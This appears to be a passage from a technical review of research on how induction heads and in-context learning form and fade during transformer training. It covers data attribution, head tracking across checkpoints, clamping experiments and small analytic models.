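Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the particular passages that build an induction head in ordinary training text. For each passage *z*, they estimated how giving it more weight in training would affect the head:

*I*(*z*) = −∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*f*

Here *L*(*z*) is the model's loss on the passage and *f* measures how well the head performs induction. The two gradients (∇) show how *L* and *f* respond to small changes in the head's own weights, and *H* corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Calculating *H* exactly would take too much computation, so the estimate uses an approximation. It also ignores any effect a passage has through other heads, such as the previous-token head that an induction head depends on.

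Since such a score might be wrong, they tested it by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when the heads form, keeping the original settings, random seeds and text order. Induction heads formed later when they made a model ignore the most influential passages, at most 10% of the total, and sooner when they repeated those passages. Ignoring or repeating the same number of random passages had almost no effect. The influential passages were full of repetition, such as XML, computer code, LaTeX (a typesetting language), database records and repeated strings of gibberish like "Aczg".

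No particular text seems to trigger the phase change. Influential passages were spread evenly through training, and those from well before or after the phase change worked about as well as those from the middle of it. The induction score still rose when Chen, Luo and Pan masked 95% of the passages during this period. Whichever passages the models missed or repeated, they eventually reached similar scores. So a circuit can change abruptly without an abrupt change in the training data. The similar scores also fit the finding that repetition affects the steepness of the climb more than its start, since a steeper climb reaches any given score sooner.

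Chen, Luo and Pan also found that the models' gain from context rose and fell with their induction scores, and they call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. It is more direct evidence than two curves rising together, but they changed the training text rather than the heads themselves. Repetitive passages could teach a model other ways of using its context, and they concede that hidden common causes remain possible. They also measured in-context learning with a version of the token-loss difference rather than few-shot accuracy. In Sabry and Belz's models, extra repetition did not reliably improve few-shot accuracy.

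Chen, Luo and Pan had a large language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential passages for the smallest Pythia model and write programs to generate more text like them. Adding this synthetic text to the training data raised the induction scores of four Pythia models by 10–16% by the end of the period. The 160-million-parameter model scored 0.508 without synthetic text, 0.558 with it, and 0.521 when the patterns came from its own top passages instead. Much the same patterns seem to help induction heads form in small and somewhat larger models.

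In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a faster start still matters at the end of a long training run. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens in different orders. For its first 1.2 billion tokens, one model followed a curriculum that began with passages that exercise two steps of the induction circuit together (noting the previous token and matching it), then moved to passages that mainly exercise matching. Both models learned the first step early, but the curriculum model learned to match sooner. After 82 billion tokens, it was better on held-out text than the ordinary model was after 100 billion, and it kept its lead to the end.

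Only one run of each kind was that long, but the curriculum also did better in three pairs of shorter runs, of 3 billion tokens each. Early induction heads may not have caused the lasting lead, since the new order also changed what else the model learned first. In a smaller model, moving from joint practice to matching worked better than mixing the same passages or reversing their order. It improved predictions of mathematics and code but not of web text.

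Chen, Cheng and colleagues ranked passages by their influence on the matching components of a 350-million-parameter model, once at a checkpoint where the circuit was forming and once at the model's last checkpoint. After 1.2 billion tokens of training, passages from the first ranking gave 2.6% lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) than passages from the second. With one run for each ranking, this is thin evidence that finished models are not always enough, but in this case the intermediate checkpoint held useful information about how to build the circuit, rather than what it does, that the last checkpoint lacked.

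### An early circuit made of different heads

The dates given so far are for the first strong induction head or for copying in general, but the heads that do the copying may change later. In the single-author preprint *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed individual heads through the training of three open models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters on each token. Xu examined up to ten checkpoints of each model (eight for OLMoE).

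At every checkpoint, Xu ran the models on 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B appears once and A appears again at the end. For each head, Xu divided the attention from the second A to the B by the average attention to other positions, and counted the head as an induction head if the ratio was 50 or more. Xu screened every head at every checkpoint, not only those in the final circuit, and so also found heads that showed this attention pattern and later lost it.

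Two thirds of the final induction heads already passed the screen within 0.3–2% of training. The Jaccard index between the first set of heads to pass and the final set (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) was only 0.29 to 0.33. It is lower because it also counts early heads that later dropped out.

Xu's results for Pythia 1B imply that five heads pass the screen at 6 billion tokens and three pass at the end of training, with two heads in both sets. So two of the three final heads (67%) were present early, but the Jaccard index is 0.33, because the sets share two of six distinct heads. At the early checkpoint, you couldn't tell from the screen which two of the five would last. Xu's conclusion that finding a circuit doesn't require the final model therefore holds for finding most of the final heads, but not for knowing which ones they are.

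The overlap is also low in OLMo, but there it is because heads joined the circuit and none left. Xu's figures for this model are not quite consistent. Xu reports that two of the three final heads passed at 10 billion tokens, and also that the circuit first appeared at about that point. But if the overlap is a third and no heads left, only one of the three can have been in the circuit when it first appeared.

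The dates are also rough. Xu puts Pythia's induction circuit at about 6 billion tokens, but the previous checkpoint in the main series was at 1.1 billion. Xu also checked the model at 2.1 billion and found a head with a ratio of 125, far above the threshold. At least one strong induction head must therefore have formed between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, soon after the 0.82 billion where the climb begins according to the timing formula. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already contains induction heads, so 20 billion is only an upper limit on when they formed.

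A head's output may start to vary along more independent directions before the head specializes, which would be an earlier sign of the change. In what became Pythia's strongest induction head, the number of directions rose from roughly 3 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion, when the head did not yet attend in the induction pattern at all. The rise came before the induction pattern in all ten final induction heads that Xu checked across the three models. But the same rise precedes other specialized roles, so it can't be used to predict which role a head will take on.

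### What became of the heads that left

A head that loses the attention pattern that defines an induction head may still contribute to induction. To test this, Xu set the outputs of such heads to zero and measured how often the model still predicted B after the second A in sequences of the form A B … A.

In Pythia, removing the three heads that later stopped acting as induction heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points at the early checkpoint. Removing the same heads from the finished model did not lower accuracy. This is close to what Saphra means by a vestigial structure, except that these heads had taken on a new pattern, attending mostly to the first token whatever the text.

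The two strongest early heads in OLMoE changed in another way, coming to attend to the earlier A itself instead of the B after it. The ratio for one of them fell from 156 to 1, so it no longer passed the screen for induction heads. Yet removing it from the finished model still lowered performance by 3.1 points, far more than removing random heads from the same layer. Another OLMoE head that no longer passed the screen had switched to attending to the first token, as in Pythia, and removing it lowered performance by only 0.3 points.

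Finding the earlier A is a natural first step towards copying what came after it, and Olsson and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 has an alternative mechanism that works this way. Xu found further support in an OLMoE head that attended to earlier copies of the current token at every checkpoint but never passed the induction screen. Removing this head caused a 3.2-point drop, compared with about half a point for random heads.

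The finished models get only 4–5% of these random sequences right, so a loss of three points is large. But one unlucky set of control heads could also shift the result by several points, so Xu compared each result with four to eight such sets. OLMoE is the only one of the three models in which departed heads still contributed to the circuit, and each model was trained only once.

These ablations use the finished weights, so discovering that the screen misses useful heads didn't require earlier checkpoints, as the head that never passed the screen shows. The training history did give Xu a reason to test the two heads that had stopped passing, and it explains how a head that looks unrelated to induction became part of the circuit.

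### A later change: attention sinks

Heads that attend mostly to the first token, whatever it is, are called attention sinks. The idle induction heads that Elhage and colleagues saw are one example. Even an idle head has to attend to some token, and the first is always available.

Xu counted a head as a sink if attention to the first token was its strongest pattern, at 30 times the average for other positions or more. In OLMo and OLMoE, most sinks formed long after the induction heads:

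| Model | At least three induction heads | 10% of heads are sinks | 50% of heads are sinks | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 6 billion | 300 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion | 264 billion | 3,048 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 41 billion | 419 billion | 5,117 billion |

The separation is clearest in OLMo, which had induction heads but no sinks at 52 billion tokens. Sinks made up 7% of its heads at 117 billion tokens and 70% at 264 billion. Xu calls this a sharp transition, but the two checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, so the change could have been gradual. In OLMoE the rise was slower. Sinks made up a tenth of its heads at twice the token count at which Xu first saw induction heads, and half at 21 times that count, so the apparent delay depends on which share is used as the milestone.

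Sinks also developed differently from induction heads. Heads that became sinks stayed sinks. They formed first in the middle layers and then spread outwards, but never appeared in the first two layers of any model. Xu thinks sinks are not useful in the first two layers because the inputs to those layers contain too little information from other tokens, but did not test this.

Xu may have overcounted the sinks by identifying them on random tokens. A head that specializes in French grammar, for example, has no grammar to process in such a sequence and might attend to the first token only for that reason. Still, much of the attention in OLMo changed its pattern long after the induction phase change had ended, so a study that stopped after the first bump in the loss would have missed it.

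### Dating thousands of features at once

The studies above follow one kind of head at a time. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) instead worked out when thousands of features formed. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that responds to a recognizable kind of text, such as mentions of magazines. They used a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into a few active features at a time. Their crosscoder covered 32 Pythia checkpoints at once, with one shared list of features and a separate vector for each feature at each checkpoint. The vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present, so it is near zero before the feature forms. Using one crosscoder for all the checkpoints avoids fitting a tool to one checkpoint and then using it on another.

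In the middle layers of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, some features were present before training began. Most of the others started to form around step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens, and most lasted through more than 60% of the checkpoints. Features also changed direction sharply at about that step, so a feature's vectors before and after it were nearly unrelated. Because so many structures formed at about the same time, the appearance of a new ability then is weak evidence that any one of them produced it.

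In the larger model, Ge and colleagues also identified features related to the induction circuit. Features that respond to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which are active on the second A of a repeated pair AB and help predict B, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order would be expected if induction builds on information about previous tokens, though simpler features tended to peak earlier in general.

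The later date, 21 to 210 billion tokens, probably doesn't contradict the one or two billion for induction heads, because the two methods date different things. A head can attend in the induction pattern long before the model has developed hundreds of separate features for particular kinds of repetition.

The prefix-matching score, Xu's screen and the rules for picking out induction features all test for the A B … A pattern already known from finished models. We therefore can't tell from the dates they give whether that description of the circuit is complete. For the OLMoE heads that attend to the earlier A, only an ablation showed that the screen had missed part of the circuit.

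## How an induction head is assembled in small models

Researchers can tell when induction heads appear in a language model, but they have few ways to find out why the heads appear abruptly. No special text seems to trigger their appearance, and each training step adjusts the weights only slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* that the effect of the training text accumulates steadily until it crosses a threshold, but this leaves open why there is a threshold. Small models trained on artificial tasks are better suited to this question because researchers can alter one part of the model during training and see how the rest develops.

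### A task with new labels every time

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The model had to give that character's label, so for the sequence "K, 3, M, 1, K" the answer was 3. The labels came from a set of five and changed at random between sequences, so memorising a character's label was useless. There were 50 characters and 78,400 different training sequences, and a training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

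The model first learned to use its context to narrow the five possible labels to the two in the sequence, but it could not yet match a character to its label. It divided its probability about equally between the two, which gave it an accuracy of 50%, compared with 20% for guessing among all five. The loss stayed near 0.69 for some time, then suddenly fell almost to zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The trained model also handled characters it had never seen and pairs of labels it had never seen together, so it had learned a general procedure.

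### Why several gradual changes can look like one sudden change

An induction head is useful only if several things work at the same time. As an illustration, suppose that a circuit has three parts with strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, and that its loss is ½(1 − *abc*)². Each part starts at 0.1, and the loss is zero when all three reach 1. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the first part changes at the rate

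d*a*/d*t* = (1 − *abc*) · *bc*

and the other two follow the same rule. How fast each part grows therefore depends on how strong the other two are. At the start, *bc* is only 0.01, so *a* hardly moves.

| Time | Each part | Product *abc* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.492 |
| 6.7 | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.473 |
| 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.383 |
| 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.037 |

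In the first five time units every part doubles, but the loss falls by little more than 1%. The parts take about 8.1 units to reach 0.5 and only about 1.4 more to reach 0.9, and over two thirds of the loss disappears during those 1.4 units. The loss drops suddenly because each part grows faster as the others get stronger, under the same rule throughout and without any outside event.

If *c* is 1 from the start, the other two parts begin ten times as fast and reach 0.5 in about 1.7 units instead of 8.1. If *b* is also 1, *a* starts at nearly full speed and slows as it approaches its target, so the loss decays exponentially without a plateau.

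Singh and colleagues used a version of this model with three vectors instead of three numbers. They proved that the point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle point, where the loss is flat but falls in some directions away from it. Near that point, the loss falls in proportion to the cube of the vectors' size, or to the square if there are only two vectors. This makes a circuit with more parts harder to get started.

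The toy model also suggests a test for real circuits, in which researchers supply some parts of a circuit and train the rest. If the loss still plateaus and then drops, some of the remaining parts probably depend on each other. If the loss falls smoothly, they probably don't.

### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

Singh and colleagues applied this test by clamping, which means fixing chosen activations throughout training while the rest of the network learns. They compare clamping to optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to control the activity of chosen neurons in a living brain. Researchers have since used clamping to study why in-context learning sometimes fades.

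Singh and colleagues fixed what a part of the network computes, but not which weights compute it. Fixing the weights would have been simpler but misleading. When they gave a new network the finished first layer of another, the new network learned much faster if both had started from the same random weights. Networks can store the same information in different directions of their vectors, so a second layer that starts from one set of random weights may be poorly suited to a first layer that was trained from another.

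| What the researchers supplied | What the model still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The previous-token head's whole job | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop in under 40% of the time |
| The previous-token head's job and matching | Copying | Smoothly |
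| Copying | The previous-token head's job and matching | Short plateau, then a drop in about a quarter of the time |
| The previous-token head's job and copying | Matching | Nearly smoothly |

They concluded that the phase change comes mainly from the interaction of three subcircuits: the previous-token head in the first layer, the induction head's matching, and its copying of the label. In earlier explanations, researchers had given little attention to copying, which seemed easy.

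This is stronger evidence than a series of checkpoints could provide, and the result held for five random starting points. But none of the clamps left the first-layer subcircuit to learn alone, so the experiments don't show directly that it would develop smoothly. Clamping the first layer also made the remaining task slightly easier, because it kept the previous token's information separate from the rest of the vector instead of adding it in.

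Clamping also revealed a circuit that ordinary training on this task did not produce. When Singh and colleagues forced one second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label, the network learned, quite smoothly, to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. They had sometimes seen this solution arise naturally when there were only two labels. They suspect that training doesn't find it with more labels because a half-formed version works too poorly across different pairs of labels.

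### How the data changes the timing

The phase change came later when Singh and colleagues added either more characters or more labels. The two delays look alike in ordinary training, but clamping showed that they have different causes. Adding characters slowed only the learning of matching, and adding labels slowed only the learning of copying. This makes sense, since the model has to distinguish more characters to match and reproduce more labels to copy.

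The pattern held for most random seeds, though models sometimes learned 15 labels as quickly as 10. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not test this.

They also tried to find these causes from the checkpoints of an ordinary run, using a progress measure, a quantity that tracks the growth of a known circuit during training. At each checkpoint, they gave a head perfect attention and measured how well the network could then copy. By this measure, copying improved abruptly, although it develops smoothly when the model has perfect attention from the start of training. The illustration above shows why. In an ordinary run, *a* also grows slowly and then surges, because its growth depends on *b* and *c*. A checkpoint record can show when a part developed, but not whether it was hard to learn or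 was held back by other parts.

Clamping takes about three times as much compute per training step as a progress measure, because the network has to be trained again. Singh and colleagues hope that parts learned in isolation will need few enough steps to keep the method practical for large models.

### Several induction heads for one job

All eight second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour, with head 3 the strongest. Removing any one of the others made almost no difference. Removing head 3 still left accuracy at about 98%, as did removing all the other second-layer heads together. So the heads did the same job, and their contributions added up.

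One head is nearly enough for the task, but the extra heads make training faster. Singh and colleagues retrained the network from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active, and did this for each of the eight. Every head learned the task, but the phase change came later than in the full network. Ablating heads in the finished model could not have revealed this benefit, because the extra heads affected how quickly the model learned the task.

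Head 3 learned fastest by itself and also formed first in the full network, as we would expect if heads formed in order of learning speed. But the rest of the order didn't match. Head 1 formed second in the full network but was the third slowest alone. Singh and colleagues considered whether later heads form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones, and found mixed evidence. Head 3 alone failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 sequences, and other heads also tended to do worse than usual on those sequences, which suggests that the sequences were just hard. But heads 1 and 5 made almost no mistakes copying two labels that head 3 got wrong relatively often.

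The first layer had three previous-token heads, each of which could support at least one of the strongest induction heads. When the researchers held the second layer's attention fixed, removing all three left accuracy at 99.85%, while removing the other five first-layer heads lowered it to 34%. When they instead held fixed the information that second-layer heads pass on and let their attention change, removing the three lowered accuracy to 70%, while removing the other five left it at 99.3%. So the previous-token heads direct the second layer's attention, while the other heads contribute to what it copies.

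### From thousands of weights to three numbers

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, used mathematics to derive three parts very similar to those Singh and colleagues found by experiment. Their task is also to label a repeated item, after *N* pairs of items and labels, but the items and labels are random vectors. The model has two attention layers with one head each, and an output layer. Each layer appends its result to the existing vector instead of adding it in, which keeps the different pieces of information separate.

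If the vectors have length *D*, the model has 28*D*² weights, which is 28,672 for a length of 32. Muşat and colleagues proved that if every weight starts at zero, 19 numbers describe all the weights throughout training, whatever the size of the model. The items are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating them all leaves the data the same on average, and the average gradient must have the same symmetry. As a result, each block of weights either stays at zero or remains a simple matrix described by one or two numbers. The proof assumes that each step uses the gradient averaged over all possible data, but models trained on ordinary random batches ended up with nearly the same structure.

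Only three of the 19 numbers became large:

- *α* sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it.
- *β* sets how strongly the repeated item attends to the label that follows its earlier occurrence.
- *γ* sets how strongly the output copies the label that the second layer found.

Muşat and colleagues then trained only these three numbers and held the other 16 at zero. The loss followed much the same course but fell slightly sooner, so none of the other 16 was a stepping stone of the kind Saphra describes.

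The equations show how much *α* and *β* depend on each other. In the version of the task where the repeated item always comes from the last pair, its attention to the correct label is

*s* / (*s* + 2*N* − 1), where *s* = exp(*β* · e^*α* / (e^*α* + 2*N* − 2))

With 16 pairs and *α* and *β* both at zero, the correct label gets 1/32 of the attention, or 3.1%. Raising only *β* to 5 increases this to 3.7%, and raising only *α* to 5 has no effect. Raising both to 5 increases it to 67%.

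The three numbers always pass 0.5 in the same order, with *γ* first, then *β*, then *α*. Copying can develop first because even untrained attention returns an average of the whole context, which includes the correct label. The label's share of that average shrinks as the number of pairs grows, so the time *γ* needs is proportional to *N* for long contexts. Matching then relies on the faint trace of each item that the untrained first layer passes on to its label. Two weak signals multiply here, so *β* needs a time proportional to *N*². Once *β* and *γ* have grown, the first layer receives a strong gradient toward attending to the right item, and *α* grows as well.

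For long contexts, the time until the whole induction head forms therefore also grows roughly with the square of the number of pairs. This result requires more assumptions than the reduction to 19 numbers. It assumes that only the three numbers can change, that the input vectors are all at right angles, and that the repeated item always comes from the last pair. Simulations under these conditions agreed with the predicted growth.

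### From common sequences to induction

The label tasks reward little besides induction, but real text also rewards n-gram prediction, which means predicting the next token from the few just before it. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) combined the two in artificial text. Most characters followed one another as often as they do in Shakespeare, but each sequence also had some trigger characters, each always followed by a partner chosen for that sequence. If "q" was a trigger with the partner "e", "e" came after every "q" in that sequence. When a trigger reappeared, two-layer models predicted its partner with at least 95% accuracy, and one-layer models with about 55%.

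The models learned the general character pairs quickly and induction more slowly. To see how the induction circuit formed, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model and froze different weight matrices for the first 300 steps. The weights that control attention learned nothing until the output weights had learned to copy, but the output weights could learn while attention was still spread evenly over the context. After copying, matching was easier to learn before the previous-token step than after it. Muşat and colleagues later derived the same order. Bietti and colleagues also proved that three gradient steps, one for each of these sets of weights, can build the circuit in an idealised setting. The proof fixes the order in advance, so the freezing experiments are better evidence for it.

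Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, worked out how long the move from n-grams to induction takes in a model with only six trainable numbers. One part of its task was to repeat the token two places before the current one, which requires only a sense of position, and the other part was induction. The model learned most of the position rule first. Its error on the induction part then stayed on a plateau and fell suddenly, before both errors approached zero. Up to a constant factor, the length of the plateau is

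(1 + *r*)² · *L* · log(1/*σ*) / *w*²

Here *r* is the weight of the position rule relative to induction, *L* is the sequence length, *σ* is the initial size of the trainable parameters, and *w* sets how selective the induction rule is. Doubling *L* makes the plateau last twice as long, and so does reducing *σ* from 0.01 to 0.0001.

Wang and colleagues identify two causes of the delay. First, matching depends on the product of two small numbers, a query weight and a key weight, so it grows slowly at first, as in the three-part illustration. Position is controlled by a single number, so it avoids this slow start. Second, induction accounts for only a small share of the initial loss in long sequences, which weakens the gradient towards learning it.

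They trained the first layer to completion before starting on the second, so the model already had a working previous-token head when the plateau began. Their theory therefore explains the delay before the model learns matching, but not how the whole circuit forms. Training the layers in this order also helps explain why their plateau grows in proportion to the context length rather than its square. The equations of Muşat and colleagues would also give linear growth if the first layer were already trained, because one of the two weak signals would be gone.

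### Where language models differ

These detailed analyses all concern two-layer models without ordinary MLPs, trained on artificial sequences. At least two of their results do not seem to carry over directly to language models.

The parts of an induction head form in different orders in different models. The previous-token step comes last in the small models of Bietti and Muşat, but it came first in Ge and colleagues' study of Pythia and in the models of *What Should Data Teach?*. This is probably because knowing the previous token is useful by itself in ordinary text, where it improves n-gram predictions. A language model can therefore develop previous-token heads before it has any induction heads that use them, whereas in the label task they have no use apart from induction.

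The other is the effect of context length. According to Aoyama and colleagues' formula, induction heads start to form after about 35% fewer updates when a language model's context size is doubled, while in the label task a longer context slows the process. In the label task, the model makes one prediction per sequence and every added pair is a distraction, whereas a longer passage of real text gives the model more predictions to learn from and more repeated word pairs for an induction head to use.

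## In-context learning that appears and then fades

In the label tasks of the last section, each item's label changed from one sequence to the next, so a model could learn the label only from the prompt. If every item keeps the same label throughout training, a model can also memorise the labels and ignore the prompt's examples. Models trained this way often use the examples early in training and later stop, although the examples remain just as informative.

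### A task with two solutions

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues designed such a task to find out what kind of training data leads to in-context learning. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence had eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image for the model to label. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth image's character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could either copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights. A second character also appeared three times, so choosing the most frequent label would not work. The other sequences were drawn at random, so their prompts rarely contained the label the model needed.

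Training accuracy can't distinguish the two solutions, so Chan and colleagues used two kinds of test prompt. To measure in-context learning, they took two characters that the model had never seen and labelled them 0 and 1 at random. Guessing between the two labels gives 50% accuracy. To measure in-weights learning, they kept the usual labels but left the final image's character out of the examples before it. A guess is then right about once in 1,600 times.

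In-context learning became stronger when the training data had a larger share of bursty sequences, more characters, more variation between images of the same character, or several labels per character (with one label used consistently within each sequence). The last three changes make memorising harder. In-weights learning usually weakened as in-context learning grew. The two coexisted when some characters were much more common than others, as some words are in natural language. If the tenth most common character appeared a tenth as often as the most common one, a model could memorise the common characters and still learn new ones from the prompt. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, did not learn in context from the same data.

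### Longer training

Chan and colleagues trained their models for about 500,000 steps. Some models gained in-context learning and then lost it, but their training data included sequences whose prompts didn't contain the answer, which gave memorising an obvious advantage. In-context learning seemed stable in models trained only on bursty sequences.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained the same 12-layer model on bursty sequences for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the in-context test peaked and then declined while the training loss kept falling, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the decline. The earlier runs had ended before the peak.

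Making the model deeper had no consistent effect on in-context learning, but in wider models it peaked higher and declined more slowly. More characters and moderately unequal character frequencies also slowed the decline. With very unequal frequencies, in-context learning never appeared. When Singh and colleagues replaced the images with word vectors from the LLaMA language models, in-context learning still faded whenever it appeared.

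L2 regularisation favours small weights by adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. At moderate strengths, it stopped in-context learning from fading for as long as the runs lasted, and in some runs in-weights learning faded instead. Singh and colleagues infer that the in-context circuit needs smaller weights. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning faded again and the model also learned little in its weights. In-context learning lasted longer when the penalty applied only to the MLP layers, but still faded when it applied only to the attention layers. Earlier research had found that MLP layers store much of what a model memorises, so this result suggested that in-context and in-weights learning compete.

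### The strategy that takes over

In the 2023 study, accuracy on the in-weights test rose only very slowly as in-context learning disappeared, so it wasn't clear how the model was still solving the training task. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) answered this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Each sequence had two labelled images and a third to label, which always showed the same character as one of the first two. They rotated and flipped the Omniglot images to produce 12,800 characters for training, with 20 images of each.

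The model ended up with a hybrid strategy called context-constrained in-weights learning. Its weights store which label belongs to each character, but it can give that label only if the label appears somewhere in the prompt. Suppose that in training K always has the label 17, M has 42 and R has 8. Given "R, 17, M, 42, K", the model produces 17, even though the prompt pairs 17 with R. Given "R, 8, M, 42, K", it can only guess, because 17 is missing.

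| Type of prompt | Example | In-context learning | In-weights learning | Hybrid strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequence | K, 17, M, 42, K | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| New labels | K, 0, M, 1, K | 0 | 17 | Guess |
| Correct label missing | R, 8, M, 42, K | Guess | 17 | Guess |
| Correct label on another character | R, 17, M, 42, K | Guess | 17 | 17 |
| Labels swapped | K, 42, M, 17, K | 42 | 17 | 17 |

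The swapped prompts show which strategy dominates when both are present. In-context learning dominated at first. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the two strategies coexisted, but the model relied increasingly on the hybrid, which then took over completely. By the end, when a prompt attached the correct label to another character, the model chose the correct one of the two labels 98.7% of the time. When the correct label was missing, it got only 0.08% right, even in a run 16 times as long. Guessing among the 12,800 labels would get about a tenth of that. The 2023 test for in-weights learning also left out the correct label, which explains why its scores stayed so low.

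In the final model, each second-layer head attends from the last image to the label that the character in that image had in training, and copies that label. It does this regardless of which image now precedes the label. When Singh and colleagues forced a head to attend more to one label or the other, its output followed its attention almost perfectly.

### A shared second layer

Singh and colleagues found that these second-layer heads had earlier served as induction heads. The first layer changes. While in-context learning dominates, it contains previous-token heads, which attend from each label to the image before it. Later, the first-layer heads attend from each label to itself. Singh and colleagues think these heads now convert a label into a typical image of its character, so that K matches 17 wherever 17 appears, but they could not verify this directly.

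They tested the sharing by combining layers from different checkpoints of the same run. When they gave earlier checkpoints the final second layer, every checkpoint from after the induction heads had formed behaved almost exactly as before. So the final second layer could still do in-context learning when paired with an early first layer, even though in-context learning was gone by the end of training. When they instead kept the first layer from one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, the strategy stopped changing.

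Singh and colleagues next tested whether the hybrid helps in-context learning emerge. They trained a network on sequences with randomly changing labels, which only in-context learning can solve. Its loss got stuck on a long plateau, even though the same kind of network had quickly developed in-context learning on data that didn't require it. The network learned quickly when they fixed its second layer and output weights at their final values from the ordinary run. They adapted this approach from the clamping method that some of them had used to study how induction heads form.

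But those fixed weights came from a model that had once learned in context, so they might have retained something from that period. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another network only on prompts that attach the correct label to a different character, which makes in-context learning useless. They fixed second-layer and output weights from this run in a new network and again trained the rest on randomly changing labels. In-context learning emerged only with weights taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into the run. So training for the hybrid alone can produce a second layer that works for in-context learning, though only until that layer becomes too specialised.

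A fully formed hybrid has the opposite effect. When Singh and colleagues continued training late checkpoints from the hybrid-only run on ordinary bursty sequences, in-context learning never appeared. It appeared and then faded when they started from early checkpoints. This could explain why Chan and colleagues saw little in-context learning when the training data had few characters, since a model can memorise a small set before the in-context circuit forms.

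Singh and colleagues ruled out the possibility that in-context learning was a stepping stone to the hybrid, of the kind Saphra describes. When they prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid developed on much the same schedule. Instead, the hybrid, which dominates later, helped in-context learning, which dominates first. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

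### A loss function for two strategies

Singh and colleagues reduced this account to four vectors, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, which gradient descent moves towards target values marked with a star:

Loss = (‖*a*\*⊗*b*\*⊗*c*\* − *a*⊗*b*⊗*c*‖² + *μ*) × ‖*d*\*⊗*b*\*⊗*c*\* − *d*⊗*b*⊗*c*‖² + *α*‖*a*⊗*d*‖²

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the others, and ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the result. The vector *a* represents what the first layer does for in-context learning, *d* represents what it does for the hybrid, and *b* and *c* represent the second-layer parts that both strategies share. The first bracket is the error of in-context learning plus a constant *μ*, and the factor after it is the error of the hybrid. Because the two are multiplied, progress on either strategy lowers the loss. The last term penalises the model for having both *a* and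 *d*, since the first layer can't fully serve both strategies.

In a simplified example, each vector is a single number whose target is 1, *μ* and *α* are both 0.1, and *b* and *c* have already reached 1.

| State | *a* | *d* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy yet | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| In-context learning only | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| In-context learning and half of the hybrid | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Both in full | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
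| Hybrid only | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In-context learning removes most of the loss, but because of *μ* it can't remove the last 0.1, which a growing *d* can. Once *d* is large, the last term pushes *a* back towards zero, and in-context learning fades. Cooperation comes from *b* and *c*, because *a* hardly grows while they are small, as in the three-part illustration of the last section. Anything that strengthens *b* and *c* for the hybrid therefore also speeds up in-context learning.

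In-context learning comes first in the simulations because *d* has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20, and longer vectors are learned more slowly. Singh and colleagues chose these sizes and a positive *μ* to match what they had already seen, so the rise and fall of in-context learning in the simulations is not independent evidence. But in the simulations the hybrid also got briefly worse just as in-context learning was nearly complete, and they found the same small dip when they re-examined the real transformer.

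The model also implies a way to make in-context learning last. If *μ* is zero, either strategy can remove all the loss, and the faster one stays. In the real task, in-context learning has to match two different drawings of the same character, while the hybrid matches a drawing to a fixed label. Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by making the relevant image in the prompt identical to the final image. Each character still had 20 drawings across the training set, so memorising was no easier than before. With this change, in-context learning persisted in the two-layer model. It also showed no sign of decline in the 12-layer model from 2023, though even in that model's ordinary run it had not completely faded by the time training stopped.

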